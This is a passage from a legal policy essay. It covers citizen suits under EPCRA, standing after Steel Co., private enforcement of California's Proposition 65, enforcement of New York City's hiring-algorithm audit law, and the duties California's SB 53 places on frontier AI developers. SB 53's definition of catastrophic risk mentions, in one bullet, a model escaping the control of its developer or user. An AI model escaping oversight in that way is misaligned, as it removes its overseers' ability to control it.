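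The lawyer also agreed, in answer to Justice O'Connor, that EPA could still seek a penalty for every day the forms were late, which is the best reason to doubt that waiting is safe. EPA receives a copy of every notice letter, and a company that responds by filing seven years of old forms has more or less admitted that it broke the law. But EPA did nothing to the Steel Company, and a staff of 20 can't follow up everything. A notice letter's deterrent effect now depends largely on whether EPA reads it and acts.

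There is a case for leaving that decision to EPA. The Sixth Circuit thought the agency should be free to forgive a company that now complies, without worrying that a private group will sue the company years later. But according to Dellinger and colleagues, EPA knew of no EPCRA citizen suit that concerned only violations that had ended before the notice letter. The government wanted a rule that allowed suits over violations still going on when the letter arrived, which would have dealt with most of the Sixth Circuit's worry.

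The critics seem right that the ruling weakens the incentive to file on time, at least for a first offence. "Evisceration" is too strong, though, because a company that ignores the letter still faces a suit, penalties and the plaintiff's legal bill. Congress could also change the remedies, a possibility Hecker (1998) explores in *EPCRA Citizen Suits After Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment*. The majority's remark about penalties payable to CBE suggests that Congress could, for example, give the plaintiff some of the money.

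### When missing information counts as an injury

*Steel Co.* left open whether going without information is a real injury. The Court took this up less than three months later in *FEC v. Akins* (1998). A group of voters believed that a lobbying organisation, the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, met the legal definition of a political committee and so had to disclose its donors and spending. The Federal Election Commission disagreed, and the voters sued it. The Court held that they had standing, even though millions of other voters lacked the same information. If they were right about the definition, federal law entitled the public to the information, and it would have helped them judge candidates.

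*Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000) concerned remedies. Laidlaw ran a waste plant in South Carolina that repeatedly discharged more mercury into a river than its permit allowed. People who lived nearby had stopped fishing and swimming there because they were worried about pollution. Environmental groups sued under the Clean Water Act, and Laidlaw went on breaking its limits after the suit began. The Court held that civil penalties could redress the neighbours' injury by deterring further violations, even though the money would go to the Treasury. Healy, in an article on the case, contrasts this with the narrow view of remedies in *Steel Co.*

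The two decisions are compatible because the Steel Company had stopped violating the law before CBE sued, and Laidlaw had not. Once a suit has properly begun, a defendant that starts complying has to show that the violation could not reasonably be expected to recur, which is difficult. A company is therefore in a far better position if it files its missing report the day before the complaint than the day after.

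A company can also use the notice period to seek a government suit that would block the citizen suit, as *Laidlaw* shows. After the groups gave notice, Laidlaw asked the state's environmental agency to sue it. Laidlaw's lawyer drafted the agency's complaint, and the two sides settled for $100,000 on the last day before the groups could go to court. Under the Clean Water Act, the state's case would have blocked the groups' suit if the state had prosecuted it diligently, but the trial judge found that it hadn't. To use this tactic under EPCRA, a company would need to persuade EPA itself, rather than a state agency, to bring the case.

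*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) made informational injuries harder to prove. TransUnion, a credit bureau, had wrongly marked thousands of people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Court held that 1,853 of them could sue for damages over the false alerts, because TransUnion had sent their reports to other businesses. The other 6,332 could not, because the false label had stayed in the company's files.

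The class also complained that TransUnion had sent them information about the alerts in a separate mailing, without a required summary of their rights. There was no evidence that anyone other than Ramirez had opened it. The Court held that the other class members had no standing on this claim, since a defective disclosure is not a real injury if it has no bad effects on the recipient. It distinguished *Akins* partly because that case involved a law requiring disclosure to the public.

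A plaintiff who wants a missing report should therefore be able to show what they needed it for and what went wrong without it. Having spent money looking for the information may not be enough, because the Court held in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) that an organisation can't create standing by spending money to gather information and campaign against a policy. CBE's investigation of the steel plant would probably do less to establish standing today, although its members could still cite the danger of living beside unreported acid.

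### A citizen suit in a federal AI law

Suppose Congress copied section 326 into a law on frontier AI. The law would require developers to publish a safety report with each new model and to notify a federal agency confidentially of serious incidents.

#### A missing report

If a developer releases a model without a safety report and ignores the notice letter, a citizen suit should work fairly well. The violation is plain and continuing, and a court can end it by ordering publication. The court could probably also impose penalties under *Laidlaw*.

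The plaintiff would still have to show an injury. A hospital deciding whether to use the model would have a strong case if it can't assess the risks without the report. A research group that regularly compares developers' safety tests might also have a strong case, if the missing report has actually stopped it from doing so. A member of the public who merely thinks the developer should obey the law would almost certainly fail.

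Citizen suits are much less suited to confidential incident reports. The voters in *Akins* wanted information that the law would have made public. If only the agency is entitled to see an incident report, a citizen who doesn't receive it has not been denied anything they had a legal right to. Citizens would also rarely know that a reportable incident had occurred.

#### A report filed after notice

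If the developer publishes on day 59 of the notice period, *Steel Co.* probably bars private plaintiffs from suing. The delay could be more valuable to an AI company than it was to the Steel Company, which only avoided some paperwork. A developer with embarrassing test results could launch its model, sign up customers for two months, and publish the results only after receiving a notice letter. The agency could still seek penalties if it had the staff and chose to do so.

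Frequent releases would give plaintiffs one advantage. EPCRA forms are due once a year, while a developer might release several models in that time. If a developer had published its disclosures late for three models in a row and had announced a fourth, a plaintiff could plausibly allege that another violation was imminent. That would make available the remedies that CBE couldn't get, perhaps including inspection of the developer's records.

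Congress could shorten the notice period, which would reduce what a developer gains by waiting. It could also give part of the penalty to the plaintiff, but after *TransUnion* a cash award wouldn't give standing to someone with no concrete injury. A safer design would let private people sue on the government's behalf for a share of the proceeds, as they can when a contractor defrauds the government. The Supreme Court accepted standing in such suits in *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000), because the plaintiff is suing over the government's injury. State courts don't have to follow the federal rules on standing, so a state legislature has more freedom to authorize private suits.

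#### A false report still online

Now suppose the developer publishes its report on time but falsely claims in it to have tested, before release, whether its model would help with biological weapons. As long as the report stays up uncorrected, the plaintiff can argue that the violation is continuing, so *Steel Co.* is much less of an obstacle.

The wording of the law could be a problem, however. If Congress copied the phrase "complete and submit" from EPCRA, the developer would argue that it had done both, even if its report was false. The Sixth Circuit's reading would support that argument, and the Supreme Court has never rejected that reading. Congress could avoid the dispute by stating that a materially false report counts as a failure to report.

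Whether the plaintiff was injured depends on what they did with the report. A company that bought access to the model because of the supposed test has a good claim to standing. Someone who never read the report is like the people who didn't open TransUnion's letters. A plaintiff who knew the statement was false wasn't misled, but may still have standing. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the Court allowed a Black tester to sue after a landlord falsely told her that no apartments were available, even though she didn't intend to rent one. That case rested on a specific right to truthful information about housing, and courts might not extend its reasoning to AI safety reports.

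Getting evidence would be the hardest part. Once the case is under way, a citizen can request the developer's internal records and question its staff under oath, which could easily settle whether the test took place. But a federal court will dismiss the complaint before then if it doesn't contain enough facts to make the accusation plausible. An outsider would find no trace of a test that never happened, so the plaintiff would probably need an employee or contractor to come forward before even sending the notice letter.

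The developer could then correct the report within 60 days and rely on *Steel Co.* Correcting the report would hurt the developer more than filing a late form hurt the Steel Company, because it would show customers and the agency that the original report was false. A developer that thinks the plaintiff has little evidence may instead deny everything and leave the report as it is, in which case the violation continues and the citizen can still sue.

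## Private suits under California's Proposition 65

In November 1986, less than three weeks after EPCRA became law, California's voters approved their own right-to-know law, Proposition 65. It requires a business with ten or more employees to give a "clear and reasonable" warning before knowingly exposing anyone to a chemical that the state lists as a cause of cancer or reproductive harm. The list now has about 900 chemicals, according to *AB 2577 (Connolly)* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Judiciary's analysis of a recent bill to amend the law. A business can put the warning on a label, a sign or a web page.

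Private parties do most of the enforcement, and they can usually find a breach without the company's help. For example, an enforcer can buy a tin of fish, see that it has no warning, and pay a laboratory to measure the lead in it.

### From notice to penalty

CalMatters' *AB 2577* (2026) reproduces the current Proposition 65 rules. As under EPCRA, a private enforcer must give 60 days' notice and can't sue if the government is already pursuing the case diligently. The notice goes to the company, the attorney general and the local prosecutor. If neither official acts, the enforcer can ask a court for an injunction and a civil penalty of up to $2,500 a day for each violation.

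A notice about a missing warning must come with a certificate of merit, in which the enforcer or their lawyer states that they have consulted an expert who reviewed data on the exposure, and that they believe the case is reasonable. The supporting evidence goes to the attorney general, who keeps it confidential. If the attorney general sees no merit in the case, they must say so in a letter to both sides. The enforcer can still sue, but the letter gives the company a good reason not to settle. A court that finds there was no exposure can examine the evidence in private and treat the suit as frivolous if the certificate had no credible basis.

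The state receives 75% of any penalty, and a private enforcer who brought the case keeps the other 25%, according to LegalFina's *Section § 25249.10*. A successful enforcer can also recover lawyers' fees from the company. EPCRA plaintiffs get no share of penalties.

Late compliance doesn't normally end the case. Anyone who "has violated" the warning rule is liable, so a company that adds a label on day 59 of the notice period can still owe penalties for earlier sales. The Steel Company, by contrast, escaped its citizen suit by filing within the notice period.

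### Why state courts can hear these cases

A private enforcer can sue over a missing warning on fish without having eaten the fish. A federal court would probably dismiss such a suit for lack of standing, but the constitutional rule on standing limits only federal courts. The Supreme Court confirmed in *ASARCO v. Kadish* (1989) that state courts can hear a case even if the plaintiff would lack standing in federal court.

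Unlike the federal constitution, California's has no clause limiting courts to cases and controversies. California courts normally require the plaintiff to have some personal stake, but a statute can remove that requirement, and Proposition 65 does so for anyone who sues "in the public interest". A company can't avoid such a suit by moving it to federal court, because a federal judge who finds that the plaintiff lacks standing there must send it back to state court.

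### Where the money goes

Private enforcers had sent more than 2,600 notices in 2026 by July, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's review, *Proposition 65 in 2026* (2026). The total for 2025 was probably higher than 4,500, because the state appears to number notices in order and Poss's *Notice of Violations of California Health & Safety Code* (2025), dated November 10, is numbered 2025-04599.

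The California Attorney General collects data on settlements, but the office's *Annual Settlement Reports* page lists yearly summaries only up to 2019. *Proposition 65*, from the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), gives more recent totals. CalChamber is a business lobby that wants to curb private suits, but it takes its figures from the attorney general's data. It counts more than 890 settlements worth $26 million in 2022, and more than 1,300 worth $101.5 million in 2024. The average settlement rose from about $29,000 to about $78,000, although a few very large ones could account for much of the increase.

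CalChamber doesn't separate penalties from legal fees. The California Attorney General's *60 Day Notice 2024-02224* does so for one settlement, in which the defendants agreed to pay $95,000:

- $76,000 for the enforcer's legal fees and costs
- $10,860 as a civil penalty
- $8,140 "in lieu of penalty"

The enforcer's quarter of the penalty would be about $2,700, so the fees were a far stronger reason to bring the case. This is only one settlement and may not be typical. Fees can also exceed penalties in cases the attorney general brings. In a 2025 settlement over cadmium and lead in seafood, the distributor Jayone agreed to pay $30,000 in penalties and $35,000 in fees, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California AG Resolves Litigation Alleging Elevated Levels of Cadmium and Lead* (2026).

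Payments in lieu of penalties have also caused problems, because they let the two sides relabel money that would mostly have gone to the state. The California Attorney General restricted these payments by regulation, partly to stop private plaintiffs from diverting penalties to themselves or to third parties, according to the office's *Final Statement of Reasons*.

### Suits for fees and warnings nobody reads

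CalChamber calls many of these cases "shakedown" lawsuits and objects mainly to the burden of proof. According to the January 2023 version of its *Proposition 65*, the enforcer only has to show that a listed chemical is present, and the business then has to prove that exposure is low enough to need no warning. The state has set threshold levels for only about 300 of the 900 listed chemicals. Proving that exposure is low enough can cost more than settling, so an innocent company may well settle.

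The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary describes decades of abuse by people who sue for quick settlements with ample fees, but it also says that many of these suits concern real violations.

The other complaint is that warnings have become so common that people learn very little from them. Adding a warning costs little and omitting a required one can cost $2,500 a day, so a company that isn't sure whether it needs one will usually add it. CalChamber thinks consumers then conclude either that everything causes cancer or that nothing does. Any disclosure duty carries this risk if companies can be penalized for leaving information out but not for adding useless information. An AI developer, for example, could fill its safety framework with every danger it can think of.

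California has changed the rules several times in response. The table draws mainly on the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2577 (Connolly)* (2026) and, for the warnings, on the California Assembly's *AB 2577 (Connolly)* (2026) and CalChamber.

| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 2001 | Enforcers must provide a certificate of merit |
| 2013 | Businesses get 14 days to fix four kinds of missing warning and avoid a suit |
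| 2017 | The attorney general must write to both sides if a case has no merit |
| 2018 | Standard product warnings must name at least one chemical |
| 2024 | Short warnings must name one too, after a three-year transition |
| 2026 | Courts must find that a settlement is in the public interest |

The 2013 change made some of the pettiest cases much less profitable, but it didn't end them. The National Law Review describes a rise in alcohol-related notices, including 143 that a single enforcer sent to Santa Monica restaurants in 2024 about missing warnings. It reports that the restaurants resolved at least five of these for $500 each.

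Bigger reforms are difficult because any amendment needs a two-thirds vote in both houses and must further the law's purposes. Bills in 2022, 2023 and 2024 would have required enforcers to supply more or fresher evidence with their notices, but none passed.

#### The attorney general's control over settlements

If an enforcer has filed suit, a court must approve any settlement in which the defendant gives something up. The attorney general reviews the terms and can object, but judges don't always agree. In 2024 the attorney general objected to a settlement with the tuna company Bumble Bee because it allowed exposure to mercury to rise without any warning to consumers, but the court approved it. In a 2014 case a judge wrote in a tentative ruling that the fees appeared excessive, and then approved them.

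In a 2024 case against Amazon, a judge did reject the fees, and the whole settlement had to wait while the parties renegotiated. AB 2577, which became law in September 2026, addresses this by letting the court approve the rest of a settlement and decide the fees later. The law also presumes that a settlement over a missing warning is in the public interest if it reduces exposure or adds a warning.

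Companies also have an incentive to treat the attorney general's silence as approval. A company called Geomar, whose settlement another private enforcer had challenged, told an appeals court that the attorney general had approved the settlement. In July 2026 the attorney general's office wrote to lawyers in the case. The letter, the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Position on Review of Settlements* (2026), explains that a decision not to object is not an endorsement.

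#### Warnings and free speech

Businesses have had more success in federal court. In 2025 a judge barred the attorney general and all private enforcers from requiring cancer warnings for acrylamide, a chemical that forms when some foods are cooked. According to the National Law Review's *Your Proposition 65 2025 "Wrapped"* (2026), the judge held that the state can't make companies repeat a claim that scientists disagree about. The attorney general appealed, but in June 2026 conceded a similar case about DEA, an ingredient in cosmetics.

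These rulings could affect AI laws too. A duty to state that a model poses a catastrophic risk would be open to the same objection. A duty to report whether a particular test took place looks much less vulnerable to that objection, because it doesn't require the developer to endorse anyone's opinion.

### Did companies change their products?

A company can avoid the warning by reducing or removing the chemical. Silent Spring Institute's *Companies quietly switching out toxic product ingredients in response to California law* (2025) summarises interviews by Jennifer Ohayon and colleagues with 32 business leaders. Of these, 78% said the law had prompted businesses to reformulate products, and 63% of the manufacturers said it also drove changes to products they sold outside California. The interviewees were very reluctant to put a cancer warning on a label. These are managers' own accounts from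 a small sample, but they suggest that the warning can work even if shoppers ignore it.

Measurements of chemicals in people's bodies give weaker support. Knox, Schwarzman and colleagues (2024), in *Trends in NHANES Biomonitored Exposures in California and the United States*, tracked 37 chemicals in national blood and urine samples from 1999 to 2016. Levels generally fell whether or not California had listed the chemical, so the law can't account for the whole decline. After California listed bisphenol A (BPA), which is used in plastics, its typical level fell by 15%, while the level of bisphenol S (BPS), a closely related chemical that wasn't listed, rose by 20%.

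Some manufacturers had apparently replaced one suspect chemical with another, BPS. The state later listed BPS also, and Greenberg Traurig reports that BPS accounted for nearly a fifth of all notices in 2025. Private enforcers can act quickly once the state lists a chemical.

### Suing over an AI company's safety statements

A laboratory can't tell a customer whether an AI developer ran the tests it says it ran. Private parties also can't sue for SB 53's civil penalties, so they have to rely on general laws against deception.

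California's Unfair Competition Law is the broadest of these laws, forbidding unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Until 2004 anyone could sue under it on behalf of the public, much as they still can under Proposition 65. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), an activist who claimed no personal harm sued Nike for allegedly lying about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The California Supreme Court let the case proceed, holding that Nike's factual claims about its own operations were commercial speech, which gets less constitutional protection. Nike settled for $1.5 million. A suit over an AI developer's false claims about safety testing would be much the same.

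Kasky couldn't bring that case today, because the law now requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. Voters added that requirement in 2004 through Proposition 64, after lawyers had used the law to extract settlements from small businesses such as car repair shops. The same complaint about lawyers has led to far milder changes in Proposition 65.

The plaintiff's loss can be small. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), people had bought working locks falsely labeled "Made in U.S.A." The court held that they had lost money if they relied on the label and wouldn't otherwise have bought the locks. A chatbot subscriber could make the same argument about a false safety claim. Users of a free version would struggle to show that they lost money, and the great majority of subscribers would struggle to show reliance, because they have presumably never opened a safety framework.

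Organisations have a better chance of establishing standing in California courts than in federal court. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted that a doctors' group had lost money or property when its staff spent time responding to an insurer's policy. The work had to serve an existing mission and be separate from the lawsuit. A research group that already compares developers' safety tests could plausibly meet that standard if a false report forced it to do extra work.

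The burden of proof is the bigger obstacle. In *National Council Against Health Fraud v. King Bio*, a 2003 case about homeopathic remedies, a California appeals court held that a private plaintiff must prove that an advertising claim is false. Only prosecutors can demand that the advertiser substantiate it. Proposition 65 roughly reverses this burden by requiring the company to prove that its product is safe enough.

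A subscriber who wins restitution under the Unfair Competition Law might get back only part of a $20 monthly fee. The state's False Advertising Law also requires plaintiffs to have lost money and offers similar remedies. The Consumers Legal Remedies Act also allows damages, but courts have disagreed about whether it covers software. Class actions could combine many small losses, unless customers have agreed to arbitrate their disputes individually.

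*Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, includes a claim of this kind. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide alleged that OpenAI had marketed GPT-4o as safe while concealing its dangers, and they cited a ChatGPT subscription fee as the lost money. But their main claims concern the chatbot's design and lack of warnings, and don't depend on showing that a published safety statement was false.

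#### Shareholders

Investors can sue under federal securities law if a company knowingly or recklessly misleads them about an important fact and they lose money as a result. This works better for false reports than for missing ones. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence doesn't count as fraud under the main antifraud rule, even when the company had a duty to disclose. An omission counts only if it makes something else the company said misleading.

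Opinions are harder to challenge than facts. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about share offerings, the Court held that a sincere opinion isn't false merely because it proves wrong. But it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about the basis for it. By that reasoning, a developer that calls a risk acceptable could be misleading people if it hid that its own testers had strongly disagreed.

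Shareholders need good evidence before they sue, because their complaint must contain facts that strongly suggest the company meant to deceive or was reckless, and they normally can't demand its documents until a judge has accepted the complaint. They must also show that the false statement caused them a financial loss, which is difficult at a company like Alphabet, where one model's safety report may barely affect the share price.

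Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, lets shareholders see some company records before suing. They must show a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing, which could come from a press report or a former employee. Since amendments in 2025, the right mostly covers formal material such as board minutes and papers prepared for directors. These might show that the board knew about a skipped test, but shareholders usually couldn't get the test logs themselves.

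## New York City's law on hiring algorithms

Local Law 144 makes employers in New York City test certain hiring software for bias and publish the results. The city began enforcing it on July 5, 2023, two and a half years before SB 53 took effect, so evidence already exists of how employers and a regulator behave under an AI disclosure law, and most of it is discouraging.

### What employers must publish

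The New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) covers some of the software that scores, ranks or classifies candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of this "bias audit" on its website before using the tool. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell each candidate who lives in the city that it will do so and which qualifications the tool will assess.

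The audit consists mostly of calculating an impact ratio for each sex, racial and ethnic group. The auditor takes the group's selection rate, which is the share of its members the tool selects, and divides it by the highest selection rate of any group. In an example in the Rules of the City of New York, a tool selects 52% of white applicants and 44% of Black applicants, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.84.

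Like EPCRA, Local Law 144 imposes only a duty to disclose, so an employer with a very poor impact ratio can publish it and keep using the tool. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) confirms that the law does not require employers to act on the results, although other laws still forbid discrimination.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of using an unaudited tool counts as a separate violation. The Rules of the City of New York set the standard amounts at $375, then $1,350, then $1,500 for every further violation. At those rates, an employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year would owe about $546,000. Failing to notify a candidate is a separate violation, so an employer that screens thousands of people without notice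 could in theory owe far more.

Local Law 144 creates no private right of action. It leaves existing rights to sue intact, so a rejected candidate can still bring a discrimination case under other laws.

### Employers decide whether the law covers them

The law applies only if a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. DCWP's rule limits this to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds.

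An employer that gives the software's score the same weight as an interview is therefore outside the law, so two employers can buy identical software and only one will have to publish an audit. *New York lawmakers aim to close loopholes NYC’s AI bias audit law*, by Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, explains that companies can properly say the law doesn't cover them as long as human managers play the predominant role.

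Companies also decide for themselves whether they must file under EPCRA, but that depends on facts that leave records, such as the number of employees and the quantity of a chemical. Whether Local Law 144 applies can depend on how much weight a recruiter gives a score, which may leave no record. An outsider has little hope of proving that an employer decided wrongly, and the law has no procedure for challenging the decision.

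### A search of 391 employers

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt to measure compliance with the law. The researchers recruited 155 Cornell University students to act as job seekers in October and November 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The 391 employers were a random sample from a list made up mostly of companies that had hired Cornell graduates.

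The researchers found audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Only 11 had published both. The rates were about the same among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, with 14 audits and 12 notices.

These figures don't show that 95% of employers were breaking the law, because an outsider who finds nothing can't tell whether the employer had to publish anything. Wright and colleagues call this problem "null compliance" and list seven possible explanations, only some of which would be violations.

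| Why a search might find nothing | Would this be a violation? |
|---|---|
| The employer doesn't use a hiring tool | No |
| It uses one but hasn't heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using a covered tool |
| It has an audit but won't publish it | Yes, if it is using a covered tool |
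| It sends notices by email or post | No, but it must still post the audit |
| It put the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly |

The students didn't submit applications, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants. The sample also leaned towards graduate jobs, and the city had been enforcing the law for only about four months.

The researchers then emailed the employers to ask what they had missed, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and two supplied audits. The other said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. This is perhaps the study's best evidence that the law changed anyone's behaviour.

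#### The missing audits are probably the worse ones

The audits that employers published were suspiciously good. As a rule of thumb, US regulators and courts often treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, and only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were that low. But in interviews for a companion study, people who work in the auditing industry said that many of the tools on the market, and possibly most, score below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it.

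Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer didn't answer their questions, and it may have stopped using the tool. The evidence for selective publication is therefore indirect, but it is hard to think of a better explanation for so few bad results.

Employers have a good financial reason to be selective, because a low published ratio could help someone sue them for discrimination. In 2023 iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a federal case over software that automatically rejected older applicants. At the city's standard rates, an employer would have to use an unaudited tool every day for about eight months to owe that much in penalties, and it would owe nothing if the city never noticed.

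The auditors who knew about the unpublished results could have told the city which employers to look at, but Local Law 144 doesn't require them to, and DCWP keeps no central register of audits.

### The state's audit of the regulator

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how DCWP enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors called the system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

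*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that DCWP relied mainly on complaints but received "very few" about hiring tools in those two years.

Some complaints may not have reached DCWP. The auditors made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's general helpline, and DLA Piper reports that 75% of those calls never reached it. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

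#### Thirty-two companies, checked twice

DCWP also reviewed 32 companies without waiting for complaints, and found one problem. The state auditors checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. These concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and whether the companies had posted the results properly. DCWP didn't accept that non-compliance was widespread.

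The choice of companies makes the result worse for DCWP. Timko and Schmidt explain that the names came from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, which had identified companies with published audits. DCWP was therefore checking employers that had at least tried to comply, and much of the evidence was on websites anyone could read. This made it easier to check than the accuracy of a chemical report, which requires pollution monitors or a plant's own records. DCWP still missed most of what the auditors saw.

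We can't tell from the 32 companies how many employers broke the law by publishing nothing, because neither DCWP nor the state auditors had a list of employers that should have published.

Lack of expertise was part of the problem. Vilda Vera Mayuga, then DCWP's commissioner, told the City Council in June 2025 that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. She said it was taking an "education-first approach" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The city's technology office had agreed to help with technical questions, but DCWP made little use of it. DCWP also didn't use its own enforcement workbook when it reviewed the 32 companies. Its education efforts seem to have been limited too, since the only events listed on its *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page are three roundtables from May 2023, before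 enforcement began.

Sources disagree about whether DCWP could have done more. Wright and colleagues say the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, while Timko and Schmidt say the law allows proactive enforcement. The second view seems closer to the text, which lets the city's lawyers go to court over a violation and doesn't mention complaints. DCWP's review of the 32 companies also shows that it didn't need a complaint to start looking. However, Local Law 144 doesn't include an audit right that would let inspectors enter a company and see how recruiters use a score.

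#### What DCWP has done since

DCWP accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, more help from the technology office, and checks on whether employers renew their audits each year. It also said it would use interviews and demonstrations of the tools.

DCWP refused to research why it received so few complaints, or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also declined to investigate every potential violation the auditors had found, though it said it might look at some. It blamed limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The resource problem is real, but the lack of evidence is a weak argument because the agency was refusing to do the work that might produce it.

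Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner of DCWP in early 2026 under the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients that November, reports that DCWP has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. It lists algorithmic decisions among the agency's priorities and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. The commissioner can also issue subpoenas, which could give the agency access to internal records that outsiders can't see.

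According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, Levine's strategy emphasizes enforcing existing laws. Local Law 144 is an obvious candidate for enforcement, but it isn't clear whether the new approach has led to any penalties under it. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) requires a study of how hiring algorithms and similar tools affect employees.

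### Why so few people complain

Someone can complain about a missing audit only if they know that an employer used a hiring tool, suspect that the law covered it, and can't find the audit. Most rejected applicants don't know that a tool was used. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* quotes a critic of the law who says that applicants just get a rejection, or hear nothing, and don't know why.

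Applicants are supposed to learn about the tool from the notice, so an employer that illegally sends no notice also keeps them from learning that they have grounds to complain. DCWP asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, which someone who never received a notice will rarely know.

A thousand violations could easily produce no complaints. Suppose an employer illegally screens 1,000 applicants without notice, 1% of them suspect a tool was involved, and one in ten of those calls 311. That makes one call on average. If the city misroutes 75% of such calls, as it did with the auditors' test calls, that call has a one in four chance of reaching DCWP. Apart from the 75% figure, the numbers in this example are invented.

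Applicants also gain little by complaining. Someone who reports a missing audit gets no share of the penalty, and the complaint won't get them the job. By contrast, private enforcers look for violations of Proposition 65 because they can recover their legal fees and keep a quarter of any penalty.

The auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the 32 companies alone, during a period when DCWP received very few complaints about any employer in the city. This is good evidence against the view, which DCWP seemed to hold, that complaints were rare because most employers complied.

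More publicity and a better helpline would help applicants who already suspect something, but wouldn't reveal how an employer weighs its scores. Wright and colleagues suggest covering any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result, and requiring employers to file their audits in a common repository. With both changes, DCWP could ask a software vendor for a list of its customers in the city and compare it with the filings to identify likely violators without waiting for a complaint.

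State lawmakers have proposed bills that, according to Fisher Phillips, would close the loophole for employers that keep humans in the predominant role and would let applicants sue employers, software developers and vendors. A right to sue would give applicants a reason to pursue violations they know about, but it would do much less for people who never find out that software rejected them.

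## Penalties and enforcement under California's frontier AI law

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, leaves penalties to the attorney general, who has few ways to learn what happens inside an AI company. New York City gave enforcement of its hiring law to an agency with far fewer lawyers, and that agency mostly waited for complaints.

### Who must disclose what

As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The heavier duties apply only to large developers.

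| What the developer must disclose | Who must do it | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers | Review every year; publish material changes within 30 days | The public |
| Transparency report on a new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | By the day of release | The public |
| Critical safety incident | All frontier developers | 15 days after discovering it | Office of Emergency Services |
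| Incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | 24 hours after discovering that risk | Police or another suitable authority |
| Summaries of risk assessments for models used internally | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses | Office of Emergency Services |

Critical safety incidents are mostly events that have already killed or injured someone or caused enormous damage, so most near misses don't count.

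Smaller developers' transparency reports need only basic facts, such as a model's release date and intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can include this information in the system card, the technical document that AI companies usually publish with a new model.

A company doesn't need to publish a transparency report for a model that it uses only internally. An earlier draft would have made developers publish their risk assessments for such models, which no major developer was doing, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Under the final version, developers send summaries of these assessments only to the state, and the duty covers only assessments that they actually carry out.

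#### The ban on false statements

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading" statement about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also must not mislead about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban could cover an interview or a blog post, because it isn't limited to the documents the law requires.

Catastrophic risk has a narrow meaning, however. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

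- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user

A lie about how often a chatbot gives bad medical advice would normally fall outside SB 53, though it might break other laws.

The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. A statement has to meet both conditions, so a sincere but careless claim can still break the law. The attorney general therefore doesn't have to prove that anyone at the company knew the claim was false. Defendants normally have to prove that an exception applies. If courts follow that rule here, a developer would have to give its reasons for saying that a model was safe.

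### Companies write their own rules

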